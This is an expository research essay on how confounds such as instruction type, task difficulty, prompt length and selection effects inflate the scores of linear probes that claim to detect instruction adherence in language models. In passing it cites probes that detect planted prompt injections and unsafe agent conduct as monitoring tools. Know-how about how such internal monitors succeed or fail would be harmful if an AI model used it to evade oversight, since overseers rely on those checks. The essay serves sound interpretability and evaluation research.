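# Confounds in Probing Studies of Instruction Adherence in Language Models

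## What a probe for instruction adherence measures

A company that deploys a large language model as a customer-service assistant writes a system prompt, a standing text that comes before whatever the customer types, with rules on tone, length, topics and tools. Models break such rules fairly often. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications, each instruction with about twelve constraints. The best of the fifteen models tested satisfied every constraint in 27% of cases.

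Failures like these have led researchers to look for a state inside the model that indicates whether a rule applies to the current question, or whether the coming answer will follow it. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the model's activations while the model itself stays frozen. Several studies report probes that do this well, but a probe can also do well by detecting something that merely correlates with the label, such as the length of the prompt or a telltale word in it.

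Suppose a shop deploys a model with this rule in the system prompt: if the customer asks about a refund, answer in at most three sentences. The shop is the operator, the party that sets the model's standing rules. The rule applies to a question about a late refund but not to one about shoe sizes.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector called an activation for each token, often containing several thousand numbers. Most probing studies take activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer takes as input and adds to.

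To probe for the refund rule, a researcher might write a thousand prompts, all with the rule in the system prompt and half of them about refunds. The researcher runs each prompt through the model and saves the activation at one layer and one token. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole input and written nothing yet. Each activation h then gets a label y, 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it does not, and the researcher fits a logistic regression:

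p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the weighted sum into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training looks for the w and b that make the following loss small over N examples:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The loss grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses this same method to detect prompts in which an outsider has planted instructions. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it.

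A probe has thousands of weights and can fit chance patterns in its training set, so only its score on held-out prompts counts. Researchers usually also try many layers, and the best score among thirty layers will be high partly by luck. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which probes for unsafe conduct in AI agents, deals with this by choosing the layer on a validation portion of the training data and scoring the test set once. When prompts are variants of one another, they also need to stay together when the data is split. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) wrote four versions of each scenario and kept all four on the same side of every split, so the probe was never tested on a scenario it had been trained on.

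Plain accuracy misleads when one label is rare. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), when the system prompt and user made incompatible demands, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, followed the system prompt in only 10% of trials. A probe that ignored the activations and always answered "not the system" would be 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so this probe would score only 0.5. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trimmed the data until both outcomes were equally common. The other usual score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off between "yes" and "no", so a probe that ranks cases well can still make poor decisions if the cut-off is badly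 set.

### Four labels under one name

What the probe learns depends on y, and papers on "instruction following" have used at least four different labels.

The simplest is presence, meaning whether the prompt contains the instruction. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) paired each request with a copy that also carried an instruction, such as to write the output in JSON (a structured data format), and took the average difference between the two sets of activations. For the shop, this would mean comparing prompts with and without the refund rule.

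Applicability is whether the instruction covers the present input, regardless of what the model then does. Conditional rules are common in real system prompts and hard for models to follow. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-4o satisfied 58% of plainly stated constraints but 35% of conditional ones. The scenarios of Li and colleagues also involve applicability, though their constraints are unstated facts about everyday life rather than an operator's rules. For example, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash should infer that the car needs to be there. Their probe distinguishes scenarios in which the hidden constraint holds from edited copies in which it does not.

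Compliance is whether the response satisfies the instruction, as judged by a program or a rater. *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) uses compliance as the label and checks replies with simple programs. For the refund rule, the program would count sentences.

The last label records which of two conflicting instructions the model followed. Suppose the customer writes, "Explain my refund in at least ten sentences." No reply can satisfy both this request and the shop's instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied 41 such pairs of incompatible constraints.

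These labels often agree, which is why it is easy to slide from one to another. They come apart in cases like these:

| Customer's message and model's reply | Rule present | Rule applies | Reply complies | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late refund; two sentences | yes | yes | yes | no conflict |
| Late refund; six sentences | yes | yes | no | no conflict |
| Shoe sizes; six sentences | yes | no | not scored | no conflict |
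| Late refund, wants ten sentences; ten sentences | yes | yes | no | customer |
| Late refund, but the shop has no such rule; two sentences | no | no | by accident | no conflict |

The second row matters most for safety claims. A model may represent that the rule applies and still write six sentences. Li and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A probe on its activations was 88% accurate at detecting whether the hidden constraint held, yet the model's answers were about ten percentage points less accurate when the constraint held than when it did not. High accuracy on an applicability probe therefore does not show whether the model will follow the rule.

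A reply can also comply with a rule that had no effect on it. Many refund questions are simple, and a model with no length limit would answer them in two sentences. When Stolfo and colleagues left format instructions out of the prompt, about 10% of replies still satisfied them. For example, a model asked to rephrase a sentence might happen to use no commas, which would satisfy a ban on commas it never received. With the instructions included, the rate was 60 to 90%. A three-sentence limit is easier to meet by chance than a demand for JSON, so the shop's rate of accidental compliance could be much higher than 10%. Running the same customer questions without the rule would measure that rate.

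A model can keep obeying a rule after the user withdraws it. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B in conversations whose constraints changed partway through. The model followed 79% of the constraints in force, but on 11% of the turns after a change it still acted on constraints the user had withdrawn. When asked to list the constraints in force, the model gave the correct list only 0.3% of the time. Applicability labels therefore have to come from how the researcher built the prompt.

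The "not scored" entry in the table affects what a compliance probe can learn. A reply about shoe sizes cannot break a rule about refunds, so a scoring program without this entry would mark it as compliant. Every question on another topic would then count as a success, and a probe could score well on "compliance" by detecting whether the message mentions refunds. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by first checking whether a constraint's condition holds, and they score the constraint only if it does.

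### What a confound does to the score

A confound is a feature that correlates with the label in the data and lets a probe predict the label without detecting the intended property. Call the label Y, the activations H and the confound Z. If Y is applicability, Z might be the presence of the word "refund". The model's activations surely carry information about which words are in the prompt, so a probe can find Z in H and use it to predict Y.

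The mutual information I(Y;H) is the amount by which knowing the activations H reduces uncertainty about the label Y, usually measured in bits. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, explains that training a probe amounts to estimating this quantity. The conditional version, I(Y;H|Z), is the reduction in uncertainty for someone who already knows Z. A high probe score shows that I(Y;H) is well above zero, but the claim that the model represents applicability requires I(Y;H|Z) to be above zero for every plausible Z.

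Suppose half the prompts fall under the refund rule, so the label has one bit of uncertainty, and "refund" occurs in 90% of those prompts and 10% of the others. The word alone then predicts the label with 90% accuracy and removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty. A probe with 90% accuracy may therefore be detecting only that word. The remaining 0.47 bits come from prompts where the word and the label disagree, such as a customer asking for "my money back" or one who writes, "I don't need a refund, just a bigger size." We can test whether the probe detects more than vocabulary only on these prompts.

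Z has to be a limited summary of the prompt. The model computes H from the prompt, so if Z were the whole prompt, H would add nothing and I(Y;H|Z) would be zero for any model and any label. "Information" also has to mean information that a simple classifier can extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) built a method on this idea in *Conditional probing*. They point out that an encrypted document holds as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. They train one probe on Z alone and another on Z together with H, and take the difference in performance. Scoring H and Z separately and subtracting can hide what H adds. If a model's activations marked only the refund cases that the word "refund" misses, they would score worse than the word does, even though they supply the information it lacks.

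Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probe predicted which of two conflicting constraints Llama-3.1-8B would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only the experimental conditions (which pair of constraints, which styles of prompt, which constraint sat in the system prompt) reached 0.80, because some conflicts nearly always have the same winner. Only the remaining 17 points are evidence of an internal signal, and they may overstate it, because the comparison classifier took the conditions as separate inputs and added up their effects. It could not easily represent a fixed preference, such as one for prose over JSON regardless of who asks for it. With that preference, the system prompt wins when it asks for prose and loses when it asks for JSON.

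*One Skill Takes Over* (2026) uses a tougher comparison. Its probe predicts which of two conflicting "skills" (files of instructions for particular kinds of work) an agent will follow when it loads both. When the pair and loading order appeared in the probe's training data, guessing the skill that usually prevails is right 96 to 99% of the time, which leaves the probe little room to do better. On unfamiliar pairs, the study did not show that the probe beat the rule "always guess the first skill", but the test was weak because it had only 16 such pairs.

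Results like this do not prove that the signal is missing. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined well-known probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status, which had scored 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations came from role-play meant to reveal those attributes, and Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation. Garg also examined published probes for whether a statement is true. When Garg trained on one set of statements and tested on another, the text classifier fell to chance, while the probes stayed at 0.96 to 0.99.

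### The main rivals

For instruction adherence, four confounds come up again and again.

Task difficulty is a confound because models fail more on hard tasks. For example, a refund that spans two orders and a gift card is hard to settle in three sentences, so a probe for compliance with a three-sentence limit may be detecting complicated cases instead.

Prompt length is a confound because an added instruction makes the prompt longer, and because customers with a complaint tend to write longer messages. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts a model's success before it starts to answer, includes a comparison classifier that uses only the prompt's word count.

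Inputs under the same rule share words because they are about the same thing. To account for this, the same work also includes a comparison with a classifier that uses the words in each prompt and gives rare words more weight.

A probe for instruction adherence can pick up output format because the activation at the end of the prompt already carries part of what the model is about to write. The direction that Stolfo and colleagues found for the JSON instruction favours tokens such as an opening brace, so it at least partly represents the coming output. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) separated whether an instruction's condition holds from the word the model is about to write. They used the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" and a second version with the animals swapped, so that the same condition called for the opposite word. By copying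 activations between runs, they found that layers 20 to 22 of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, carry whether the condition holds, and that layers from 23 on carry the answer word. Without the swap, a probe that read the answer word at the later layers would have looked like a probe for applicability.

### Decoded, represented, used

The weakest claim a probing study can make is that the label can be decoded, meaning that a probe predicts it on held-out prompts. This is enough for some purposes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, lists auditing and early detection among the proper uses of probes. A shop that wants a warning before the model breaks its rule may not care what the warning is based on, at least until customers start to write "chargeback" and a probe that depended on "refund" stops giving warnings.

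A failed probe is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researcher may have defined the labels in the wrong terms. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Garg notes that a linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty reached 0.74, below the 0.80 achievable by knowing who had placed each disc. A linear probe reached 0.99 once researchers changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty".

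A stronger claim is that the model represents the property itself. For the refund rule, this would be an adherence representation, an internal state that encodes whether the rule applies or whether the model will comply. To support this claim, the probe's score has to hold up against rival explanations, and on prompts where those explanations predict the wrong answer. The support is always a matter of degree, because researchers can rule out only the confounds that someone has thought of.

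The strongest claim is that the model uses the representation, so that a different value would have led to a different reply. No probe score can establish this. Belinkov points out that the probe is trained after the model's training has finished, so its success does not show whether the model uses the same information. Barez and colleagues add that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Testing for use requires changing the activations and observing the output. Li and colleagues did this in GPT-OSS-20B by copying in the activation from a prompt that stated the constraint explicitly, and the answer barely changed.

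## The reported instruction-following direction, and whether difficulty explains it

Heo and colleagues (ICLR 2025) made the clearest claim that a model's activations show whether it is about to comply with an instruction. They reported a single direction in activation space, which they called the instruction-following dimension, that separates prompts whose replies will satisfy the instruction from prompts whose replies will not. The direction worked on tasks the probe had never seen but failed on unseen instruction types, and there is a mundane explanation for that pattern.

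### Five instruction types and a hundred tasks

The main data set pairs each of 100 writing tasks, such as a résumé for a software engineer or a joke about programmers, with each of five instruction types, giving 500 prompts. The instructions require the model to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word at least a given number of times, end with an exact phrase, or include a number of placeholders in square brackets. The types come from IFEval, a public benchmark of instructions that a short program can check. Because every type appears with the same tasks, the topic cannot be used to identify the instruction type, and no type has harder tasks than another.

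Heo and colleagues ran these prompts through four small open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2-chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. They trained linear probes to predict compliance from activations at several layers and at three positions, which the paper calls the first, middle and last token.

"First token" refers to the activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces the first word of its reply. Only this position supports a claim about future compliance, because by the middle of the reply a required keyword may already have appeared, and a probe could succeed by detecting it. The paper also places the direction in the "input embedding space", although an embedding is usually the vector that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

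Probes applied at the end of the prompt scored an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on unseen tasks, depending on the model, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on unseen instruction types, where 0.50 is chance. Heo and colleagues suspected that five instruction types were too few for a general direction to emerge, so they tried a larger set (25 types according to the main text, 23 types in 8 categories according to the appendix). The probes still failed to generalize to new types.

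### What the instruction type predicts by itself

Some instruction types are much easier for models than others. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a companion study with the same four models, reports success rates on IFEval itself. Phi-3-mini complied with 97% of instructions about which language to write in and 11% of instructions about punctuation. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama, the rates ranged from 85% on required content, such as placeholders, to 24% on punctuation. Knowing only the instruction type is therefore enough to make a good guess about compliance.

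Suppose there are only two types, with 100 prompts each. The model complies with 90 of the keyword prompts and 30 of the end-phrase prompts, so 120 replies comply and 80 fail. These make 9,600 pairs of one compliant and one failed reply, and the AUROC is the share that a probe ranks correctly. Now take a probe that detects only the type and gives every keyword prompt the same high score and every end-phrase prompt the same low score:

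- In 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs, the compliant reply is a keyword prompt and the failed one an end-phrase prompt, and the probe ranks them correctly.
- In 90 × 10 + 30 × 70 = 3,000 pairs, both replies are of the same type. The scores tie, and each tie counts as half.
- In the remaining 30 × 10 = 300 pairs, the probe ranks them the wrong way round.

The AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81. This probe would do equally well on new tasks, because it can recognize a keyword instruction whether the task is to write a résumé or a joke. On an unseen instruction type it would score 0.5, because all the test prompts would share a type and get about the same score. A probe that detects only the instruction type therefore reproduces both reported results.

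The same sum works for any number of types:

AUROC(type only) = Σₛ Σₜ cₛ fₜ wₛₜ / (C F)

Here cₛ is the number of compliant replies of type s, fₜ is the number of failed replies of type t, and C and F are the totals. The weight wₛₜ is 1 if type s has the higher compliance rate, ½ if the two rates are equal (including when s and t are the same type), and 0 otherwise. The appendix to Heo and colleagues' paper lists compliance by type for each model on the five-type data, which is enough to calculate the formula.

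| Model | Instruction type alone | Probe on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.91 | 0.88 |

For every model, knowing the type predicts compliance better than the probe does. The probe also scores higher on models where type is more predictive. Four models is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if the probes were mostly detecting type. The left-hand column slightly overstates how well type predicts compliance, because it uses compliance rates from all the prompts. If the rates came from the training tasks alone, two similar types would occasionally be ranked in the wrong order. A probe trained on a few hundred prompts also fits noise, so a probe that detects type would score somewhat below the type-only figure.

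The comparison shows that the scores on unseen tasks are no evidence that the probes detect anything beyond type. It doesn't prove that they detect only type, because a probe might pick up both the type, imperfectly, and some real sign of compliance, and the two could add up to the same score. Balp-Straffon and colleagues included this kind of comparison, called a metadata baseline, in their study of conflicting instructions.

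An identity from Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes the point more general. Bulut studied probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem, and split the AUROC by whether the two members of each pair come from the same group:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

λ is the share of pairs that come from the same group. Bulut's groups are problems, but the algebra is the same for instruction types. In the example above, λ is 3,000 / 9,600 = 0.31, the within part is 0.5 and the between part is 0.95. Even a probe with a respectable within-type AUROC of 0.70 would raise the pooled score only from 0.81 to about 0.88, assuming that it still ranked the types equally well. The pooled score is therefore a poor instrument for finding out whether a model represents compliance. Most of its pairs compare an easy type with a hard one.

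Only the within-type part matters to the shop with the refund rule. The shop can learn by counting failures that length limits fail more often than keyword rules, but it can't learn that way which refund questions will lead the model to write six sentences.

### A signal that differs by type

A more generous reading of the same results is that a model may hold a signal that predicts compliance, but a different one for each instruction type. For required keywords, the signal could be that the words fit the topic. For an exact closing phrase, it could be some kind of plan for the ending. A probe trained on one type would then fail on unseen types because they lack the signal it learned, even though each signal is real. *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) argues for a compatible view, that models coordinate many separate skills and have no single mechanism for checking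 constraints.

Both readings predict success on unseen tasks and failure on unseen types, so neither result distinguishes them. Their predictions differ within a type. If a researcher trains a probe on the keyword prompts for some tasks and tests it on the keyword prompts for other tasks, a probe that detects only type cannot tell the prompts apart and should score 0.5. A type-specific signal should raise the score above 0.5.

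A hundred tasks are barely enough for this test. If a probe has no information, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of compliant and failed replies. When a type has 50 of each, and cross-validation lets every prompt serve once as a test case, the standard error is 0.06, so a score of 0.60 is not yet remarkable. When 90 comply and 10 fail, it rises to 0.10. With 1,000 tasks and an even split it would be 0.02, and a modest signal would show up clearly. The same arithmetic applies to the scores on unseen types. An average of 0.56 over five types of 100 prompts might be a small real effect, but it is within reach of chance for the best of four models.

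A researcher can use more data by training one probe on all the types together, after subtracting each type's average activation. This removes the constant difference between types, so the probe has to learn from differences between prompts of the same type. The researcher then scores the probe on each type separately and averages the scores. Repeating the procedure with the labels shuffled within each type shows what score to expect when there is no real signal.

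Repeating the study on current models would require harder instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports that training aimed at checkable instructions takes most IFEval categories above 90%, which leaves few failures to predict. Compliance rates also differ between models, so a repeat would need to recalculate the type-only score for each model instead of reusing the one from Llama-2.

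### Steering along the direction

As a second argument for their direction, Heo and colleagues added it to the activations during generation. If the direction carries compliance, this should make the model comply more often. For Mistral, compliance rose from 58% to 64%. Adding random directions gave 56%, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing the model. They also report that the quality of the replies was maintained.

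A probe that detected only type would not obviously produce this gain, so the gain is some evidence that the probe detects more than that. But according to a footnote, the researchers fitted the direction on the same prompts they used to measure the gain. This is less damaging than it would be for a prediction score, because they added the same vector for every prompt, and one vector cannot hold a separate answer for each. Still, the direction was fitted to these 100 tasks and five types, so the gain of six replies in a hundred is little evidence of how it would perform on new prompts. Pushing the activations the opposite way should also make compliance fall below what random directions give, but Heo and colleagues report in the appendix that the reverse push did not differ significantly from random ones.

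Another possibility is that steering works through some property that merely helps with compliance. Difficulty is a candidate, and experiments on mathematics problems, described below, provide some direct evidence for it.

### Rewording and the case against difficulty

Heo and colleagues considered whether difficulty explains the direction and argued that it doesn't. They edited prompts and looked at which edits moved the activations along the direction. The effect of rewording the prompt aligned with the direction more closely than the effect of changing the difficulty of the task or the instruction. They concluded that the direction has more to do with phrasing than with difficulty, and suggested that this may be why rewording a prompt often helps even when its content stays the same.

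The test used 20 prompts of one instruction type on two models, which is very little evidence for a general conclusion about what a direction means. The wording of the instructions can also explain the result. The five instruction types differ mainly in wording, since "make sure to include the keywords" and "end with the exact phrase" share few words. A direction that separates the types will therefore partly track how the model represents that wording, and rewording a prompt will move the activation along it. Changing the writing task leaves the instruction's wording unchanged. A direction that detects instruction type should therefore also respond more to phrasing than to difficulty, so the finding does not favour Heo and colleagues' account over the type-only one.

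The study's crossed design gives a better argument against one form of the difficulty explanation. If the probes had learned that some tasks are hard and that models tend to drop instructions on hard tasks, they should have scored above chance on an unseen instruction type, because it came with the same 100 tasks. They scored near chance, so general task difficulty cannot have contributed much. This argument is limited because differences between instruction types may have masked a weaker difficulty signal during training, and because tasks like writing a résumé or a joke don't vary much in difficulty.

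Two other forms of difficulty remain possible explanations. The first is that some instruction types are harder than others, which is the same as the type-only explanation. The second is that an instruction can be hard to follow for a particular task. For example, it is hard to write a software engineer's résumé without the words "software" and "engineer", but easy to write one without "syntax". A within-type signal could reflect this second kind of difficulty. Whether that counts as a confound depends on the claim. A model that detects a hard combination of instruction and task has information that helps predict whether it will succeed, but this doesn't show that it has any internal state about following the instruction.

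### What models encode about difficulty

In datasets with more varied tasks, difficulty is a serious alternative explanation, because models encode a good deal of information about it before they start to answer. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings for mathematics and programming problems. They used activations from the tokens at the end of the prompt, the same region that Heo and colleagues used. They measured success by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the probe ranks the problems perfectly by difficulty and 0 when its ranking is unrelated to the true one.

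The best probe reached 0.88 on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, and 0.81 on competitive programming problems. The difficulty ratings for both sets came from the results of human contestants. Model size made little difference on the AMC problems, where probes on models with half a billion parameters still reached 0.82 or more. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems rated from the results of other language models, the best probe reached only 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell think that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models. But the AMC and GSM8K problems also differ in content and range of difficulty, so the gap could have more than one cause.

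*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a follow-up that Lugoloobi also worked on, removed that ambiguity by using both kinds of label on the same AMC problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, a probe predicted human difficulty with a correlation of 0.87 and the model's own success rate with 0.64. A comparison classifier given only the problem's words reached 0.72 and 0.47, so much of the information is in the vocabulary. The researchers also found that the two kinds of difficulty diverge as a model reasons for longer. When GPT-OSS-20B used more reasoning, it solved more problems, but the probe's correlation with its success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

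A study of compliance needs to account for how hard the task is for the model being studied, which human ratings only roughly approximate. If compliance goes with success in a data set, a probe for success will look like a good probe for compliance. The follow-up's linear probes predicted success or failure on mathematics and programming problems with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.91 across models and settings, a range that includes Heo and colleagues' compliance scores of 0.74 to 0.88.

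*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether "difficulty" is only the model's uncertainty about its next word. The probe's output still correlated with difficulty after controlling for that uncertainty, which on its own predicted difficulty much worse than the probe did. A difficulty probe might also recognise only the kind of task, just as a compliance probe may recognise only the instruction type. To guard against this, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) holds out all the items of one task at a time and includes a baseline that uses only the task each item belongs to.

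Lugoloobi and Russell also steered a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along its difficulty direction. Steering towards "easy" raised its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems and shortened its answers, often by stopping it from repeating itself until it reached the length limit. They tested only this model and warn that the effect may be specific to it. If a supposed compliance direction overlaps with difficulty, steering along it could shorten replies, and more of them would then meet the shop's three-sentence limit even though the steering had not affected anything to do with the rule. To rule this out, the researcher could steer on prompts without the rule and check whether the replies get shorter there too.

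### How high difficulty alone can score

Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone, without any information from the model's reasoning, predicts whether a model will reach the right answer. Earlier work had reported that activations taken during reasoning predict this with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95. The highest scores came from points where the model had already written an intermediate answer, but one probe reached 0.84 from the first four tokens. Bulut used 192,315 public attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems, and predicted the outcome of each attempt from the outcomes of the other attempts at the same problem. This prediction scored 0.873, in the middle of the published range, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt to use.

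Bulut then rebuilt one of the published probes on a data set with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. Four tokens into the reasoning, the probe scored 0.849 across problems, close to the original's 0.84. Bulut also scored the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare, which held difficulty constant. The score fell to 0.496 and stayed near chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens into the reasoning. The probe had separated hard problems from easy ones, but it could not predict which attempts at the same problem would succeed.

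The null result has an exception that the averages obscure. A new probe that Bulut trained specifically to distinguish attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had sometimes answered without reasoning. So there was some information about individual attempts that the published kind of probe hadn't used.

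The same test can be applied to compliance, by sampling many replies to each prompt and checking whether the probe separates the compliant ones from the rest, but only with activations taken after the reply has begun. The activation at the end of the prompt depends on the prompt alone, so all replies to one prompt get the same probe score, and the within-prompt AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the model represents. A probe at that position can at most predict how *likely* the model is to comply with the prompt. To test whether it predicts this better than difficulty does, we need to compare different prompts of equal difficulty, or check whether the probe improves on a baseline that already includes difficulty.

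Bulut used the second approach in a smaller experiment with two other models. A baseline that used the problem's difficulty level, its topic, a few counts from its text and the identity of the model scored 0.83. Adding signals from the early reasoning raised this to 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain from −0.05 to +0.17. The experiment therefore did not establish a gain, though Bulut notes that it does not rule out a moderate effect.

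### Task quality and compliance as separate scores

Researchers have to score the task and the instruction separately before they can hold difficulty constant. If a model is told to answer a refund request in two sentences, it can follow that instruction and still handle the refund badly, or handle the refund perfectly but take six sentences. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how models represent instructions, uses one score for exact correct answers and another for answers of the right kind, even if wrong. For example, if the instruction is to name a country's capital, any city would count as following it.

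Heo, Xiong and colleagues showed that models' own ratings of instruction following also reflect the quality of the reply. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama to rate replies for instruction following from 0 to 9. It gave an average of 7.4 to good replies that broke the instruction and 7.0 to poor replies that followed it. The gap is small relative to the spread of the ratings, but the replies that followed the instruction should have scored higher.

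In response, Heo, Xiong and colleagues built a benchmark that holds task quality roughly constant. GPT-4 rated each reply on the task alone, without seeing the instruction, and they kept only replies rated above 8 out of 9. In the controlled version, GPT-4 also wrote the replies. For each prompt it wrote a correct reply, a plainly wrong one and a subtly wrong one, all of about the same length. If the instruction was to include the words "friends" and "Hanson", the plainly wrong reply had neither and the subtly wrong one had only one. The four models then read these replies, and the researchers trained linear probes to tell from the activations whether a reply complied with the instruction.

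The probes' scores, averaged over instruction types, were 0.72 to 0.79 for distinguishing correct replies from plainly wrong ones, and 0.51 to 0.58 for distinguishing correct replies from subtly wrong ones. The scores were computed separately for each type, so the type-only explanation doesn't apply here. That makes the first result better evidence for a representation of compliance than the earlier study's pooled scores, with two reservations. First, the models were processing finished text written by another model, so the result doesn't show that a model represents in advance whether its own reply will comply. Second, GPT-4 wrote the wrong replies when asked to disregard the instruction, while the correct ones came from the ordinary prompt. Text written to be wrong may have a recognisable style that a probe could detect.

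The subtly wrong replies are the more useful test because they resemble the correct ones in almost everything except compliance, and the probes performed close to chance on them. Failures in real use are often of this kind, such as writing four sentences when the limit was three. The scores for individual instruction types are based on little data. For example, the controlled set contains only 27 correct and 28 plainly wrong replies for instructions about language, a type with some of the highest scores.

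### Matching and stratifying

To control for difficulty in a probe for the refund rule, the shop's researcher would first run each customer question several times on the model being probed, without the three-sentence rule. The researcher would record how often the model settles the refund correctly, which measures how hard the task is, and how many sentences it uses, which measures how hard the rule is to obey on that question. An answer that naturally takes eight sentences is harder to fit into three than one that takes four. These runs leave out the rule because otherwise the measure of difficulty would depend on the compliance it is supposed to help explain.

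A few runs give only a rough estimate of difficulty. Bulut points out that a model with an even chance of solving a problem has a 31% chance of succeeding in at least three of four runs. If researchers select questions by their results in four runs, many questions of middling difficulty will therefore be classed as easy. For unclear cases, Bulut added four more runs and checked whether the pattern held in those runs alone, which had played no part in the selection.

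Once researchers have measured difficulty, they can hold it constant by matching or stratifying. In matching, they pair each question on which the model complied with one of nearly the same difficulty on which it failed, then count how often the probe scores the compliant one higher. In stratifying, they sort the questions into bins of similar difficulty, calculate the AUROC within each bin, and average the results, giving more weight to bins with more pairs of compliant and failed questions. Wide bins leave some difference in difficulty inside each bin, and narrow bins leave few pairs, so it's worth reporting the result for more than one width. If a classifier given only the difficulty measures still has an AUROC well above 0.5 within the bins, the bins are too wide.

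A comparison usually has to hold more than difficulty constant. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a study of where reasoning goes wrong, sorted cases by both their initial chance of success and the length of the reasoning, and compared them only within cells that held at least 30 near misses. For the shop, each bin has to stay within one instruction type, because bins that mix length limits with keyword rules bring back the type-only problem.

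Two replies to the same question are the closest possible match. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used such pairs, one correct and one incorrect, in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. A probe on activations taken before the model had stated an answer ranked the correct reply higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for a baseline that used question features and the model's own word probabilities. Difficulty cannot explain this result because it is identical within each pair. However, pairing replies by question does not control for where the answer appears. In a second set of 237 pairs, the correct answer came later in the text than the incorrect one 78% of the time, so the probe may have detected how close the model was to finishing.

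### Why filtering to solved tasks can backfire

Studying compliance only in cases where the model succeeded at the task is a flawed way to rule out difficulty. It is meant to exclude tasks that were too hard for the model, but success is judged from the reply, and the reply depends on whether the model complied.

Take 100 easy and 100 hard refund questions, and suppose that the model keeps to three sentences half of the time in both groups. Difficulty then tells us nothing about compliance, and a difficulty detector would score 0.5. All the replies to easy questions settle the refund. Hard questions are difficult to settle in three sentences, so only 20% of the compliant replies to them succeed, against 80% of the longer ones. Now keep only the replies that settled the refund:

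| | Complied | Did not comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Hard questions | 10 | 40 | 20% |

In the filtered data, rules are broken more often on hard questions, and a probe that detects only difficulty scores 0.64. The filter was meant to remove this confound but created it. Statisticians call this selection on a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Here, difficulty and compliance both affect whether the model solves the task, so selecting examples by whether the model solved it makes difficulty and compliance correlated. This artificial correlation can be positive or negative, depending on how the task and the rule interact.

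The quality filter of Heo, Xiong and colleagues could have a mild version of this problem where they used replies that the models wrote naturally. Some instructions, such as a ban on punctuation, make good writing harder, so replies that obey them and still score above 8 out of 9 are likely to come from unusually easy tasks. The raters didn't see the instruction, so they couldn't reward compliance directly, but compliance could still affect the quality of the text they rated.

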